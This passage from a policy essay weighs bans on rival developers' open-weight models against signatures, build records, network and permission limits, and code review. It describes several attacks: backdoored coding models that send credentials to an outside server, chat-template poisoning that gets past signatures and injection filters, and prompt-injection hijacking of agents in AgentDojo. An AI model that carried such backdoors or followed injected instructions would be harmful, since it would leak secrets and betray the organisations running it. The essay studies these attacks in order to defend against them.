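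The examiners found a lot of bad engineering. According to their 2019 report, the software for one mobile base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. Each copy needs its own security fixes, and it is easy to miss one. The National Cyber Security Centre said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The board still concluded that it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term.

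For years, the centre could not generally confirm that the source code it reviewed matched the software running on the equipment. To check, it would have had to build the program from the source and compare the two, but Huawei's build process was too inconsistent for that. Finding no problems in the source code therefore did not establish what British networks were running.

The weights of an open-weight model correspond to a finished program. The nearest thing to source code is the training data, the training code and the starting weights, which most developers don't publish in full. Even an examiner who had all of these could not read the data and see what the model had learned, whereas a programmer can often read source code and see what it does.

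Britain decided to remove the equipment because of US restrictions on Huawei, not because it had discovered a backdoor. In May 2020, the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and that the Centre could no longer be confident of assessing them. That July, the government banned new purchases of Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It expected this to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. It later moved the deadline for the most sensitive part of the networks from January to December 2023.

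The American removal programme for smaller carriers ran short of money. The carriers needed about $4.98 billion, but Congress at first provided only $1.9 billion, so they received roughly 40 per cent of their approved costs. Congress closed the gap in December 2024, more than four years after it passed the law. Some carriers had left equipment in place long after the official warning because they could not afford to replace it.

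Banning a base model would cost far less per user than removing telecom equipment, but agencies would first have to find the products built on the model.

### What a signature proves

A provenance record could make that search easier. The simplest kind is a signature on the model's files. The developer computes a short string, called a digest, from each file and signs the digests with a secret key. If anyone then changes even one weight, the file's digest no longer matches the signed one. A 27-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight takes up about 54 gigabytes, which a computer that processes half a gigabyte a second can check in under two minutes.

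Two further records cover how the developer made the model. An AI bill of materials lists its ingredients, such as the base model and the datasets. A build attestation is a signed statement from the system that ran the training. It identifies the inputs and code used and the file produced.

SEA-LION's latest version is a good example because AI Singapore discloses its lineage. A full record for it might look like this (apart from the lineage, the entries are hypothetical):

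| Entry | What a buyer can check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Digests of all released files, signed by AI Singapore | AI Singapore released exactly these files | Whether the model is safe |
| Base model: Qwen3.6-27B, with digests | The digests match Alibaba's own release | How Alibaba trained it |
| Teacher model: a larger Qwen | Which model supplied answers for distillation | Whether the answers carried hidden traits |
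| Training datasets, with digests | A copy of a dataset is the one on the list | Whether any document in it is poisoned |
| Build attestation from the training cluster | Which inputs and code the cluster recorded | Whether someone had tampered with the cluster |
| Compressed copy, with the tool and its settings | Repeating the compression gives the same file | Anything about the earlier steps |

If Alibaba had planted a backdoor before publishing Qwen, every check in the table would still pass. But the provenance record would help buyers trace the affected products once somebody discovered the backdoor.

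The attempted backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used throughout Linux, shows why it is important to check how a release was built as well as who signed it. In 2024, a maintainer who had spent about two years earning the project's trust published a release with malicious code and a genuine signature. Part of the attack was in the release package but not in the public source, so comparing the two could have revealed the tampering. Instead, Microsoft engineer Andres Freund found the backdoor after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should.

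Signatures have to cover everything in the package. Fogel and colleagues demonstrated an attack that altered chat templates and left the weights unchanged, so a signature on the weights alone would have been valid for a poisoned download. The attack added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds.

Their study also explains why the original developer's signature often fails to reach the user. Developers usually publish full-size weights, and volunteers make the compressed versions that people actually run. Compression changes every digest, so Alibaba's signature can't be used to verify a compressed copy of Qwen made by someone else. Users tend to rely on high download counts instead, but a poisoned file can also be downloaded many times. A cautious company can avoid this problem by compressing the signed original itself, because compression, unlike most training, takes little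 enough computing power to repeat.

Provenance tools exist, but their adoption is poorly measured. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of its model-signing software in April 2025, and Nvidia has signed the models in its catalogue since that year. Fogel and colleagues found provenance guarantees for templates "largely absent" from the open-weight ecosystem, whereas ordinary software has an established scheme, SLSA, for tracing a program from its source to its release. Developers who don't want to name their base model also have a reason not to publish a full provenance record. A buyer with enough money at stake can require one in the contract.

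### Controls that ignore nationality

Until agencies finish removing DeepSeek, DHS encourages them to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, improve their logs, restrict what data can be taken out and flag unusual activity. The department presents these measures as temporary, but they would be just as useful against whatever model an agency uses next.

The strictest way to limit an agent's network access is to block all outbound connections except those on an approved list. This would have stopped the Qwen upload that Cohere reported. It takes some setup and can be irritating when an agent legitimately needs a new site. An agent allowed to post to a code-sharing site could still post a secret there, so the controls must also restrict what the agent sends.

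Permission limits reduce what a coding agent can leak. The coding models that Zhan and colleagues backdoored tried to send a file of credentials to an outside server. If the agent works in a copy of the project with no credentials and no network access, this attack fails even if the trigger works every time. The agent can write its changes to a separate branch, and a person decides whether to merge them.

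Some experimental evidence supports this. In AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of simulated everyday tasks, attackers hijacked an unprotected GPT-4o agent in over half of their attempts. When the agent had to choose its tools before reading any outside material, and lost access to the rest, the rate fell below a tenth. The method can't help when the job requires the dangerous tool, such as the ability to send email for an assistant that answers customers' messages. About a sixth of the test cases had this problem.

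Filters that only check incoming text are a weaker substitute for a firewall. Fogel and colleagues ran their template attack through 3,868 agent episodes, and it got past every injection defence they tried from two benchmarks, including AgentDojo. A malicious template adds its instructions after such a filter has checked the text. A firewall avoids this problem because it checks what the agent tries to do, regardless of where the instruction came from.

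Firewalls and permission limits cannot catch insecure code that the agent writes as part of its job, so someone has to review it. Code from any model is worth reviewing. Veracode, which sells code-testing software, reported in 2025 that 45 per cent of the code samples it collected from more than 100 language models contained a known type of security flaw.

Reviewers help most when they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of flaws independently, only 9 per cent get past both. If both are models built on the same base, they may miss the same flaws, and up to 30 per cent get through. A company that uses Qwen to write its code should therefore have something other than a Qwen descendant check it, and the same applies to code written by Claude or GPT. A flaw deliberately disguised as an honest mistake will be harder for any reviewer to catch.

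### What each measure costs

Each measure weakens one of the five links in the argument for avoiding a rival's model:

| Measure | Link it weakens | Main cost | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on one developer | Planting, by that developer | Finding and replacing its products | How many derived products agencies find |
| Ally's products as the standard | Planting, by any developer in the rival country | Higher prices and dependence on the ally | Whether buyers who switch suffer fewer break-ins |
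| Independent evaluation | Escaping tests, mainly for careless flaws | Permanent expert staff | How often evaluators catch a planted trigger in a large model |
| Signatures and build records | Planting, by anyone who alters the files after release | Small for signing, larger for full records | How many widely used models have them |
| Network and permission limits | Harm in use | Setup and lost convenience | Failure rates in real companies |
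| Code review | Harm in use | Engineers' time | How well reviewers catch deliberate flaws |

None of them makes a backdoor less likely to survive fine-tuning.

A rough comparison favours limiting models' network access and permissions over banning them. Suppose that six Chinese developers are equally likely to have planted something and that an agency uses all six equally. A ban on DeepSeek removes about 17 per cent of that risk. A ban on all six removes all of it, but leaves the risk that outsiders have poisoned an American model's training data. If network and permission limits stop 90 per cent of harmful actions, they remove 90 per cent of the risk from every model the agency runs. That figure is a guess, and it would be far too high for an agent whose ordinary work is dangerous, such as one that operates a power grid.

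For a system like that, a ban on a rival's models can be reasonable even without evidence of a backdoor, because a single failure would do so much damage and there may be few safe limits left to add. Such a ban is much harder to justify for a program that summarises public documents on a machine with no internet connection. The civilian order treats both the same unless an agency obtains an exception.
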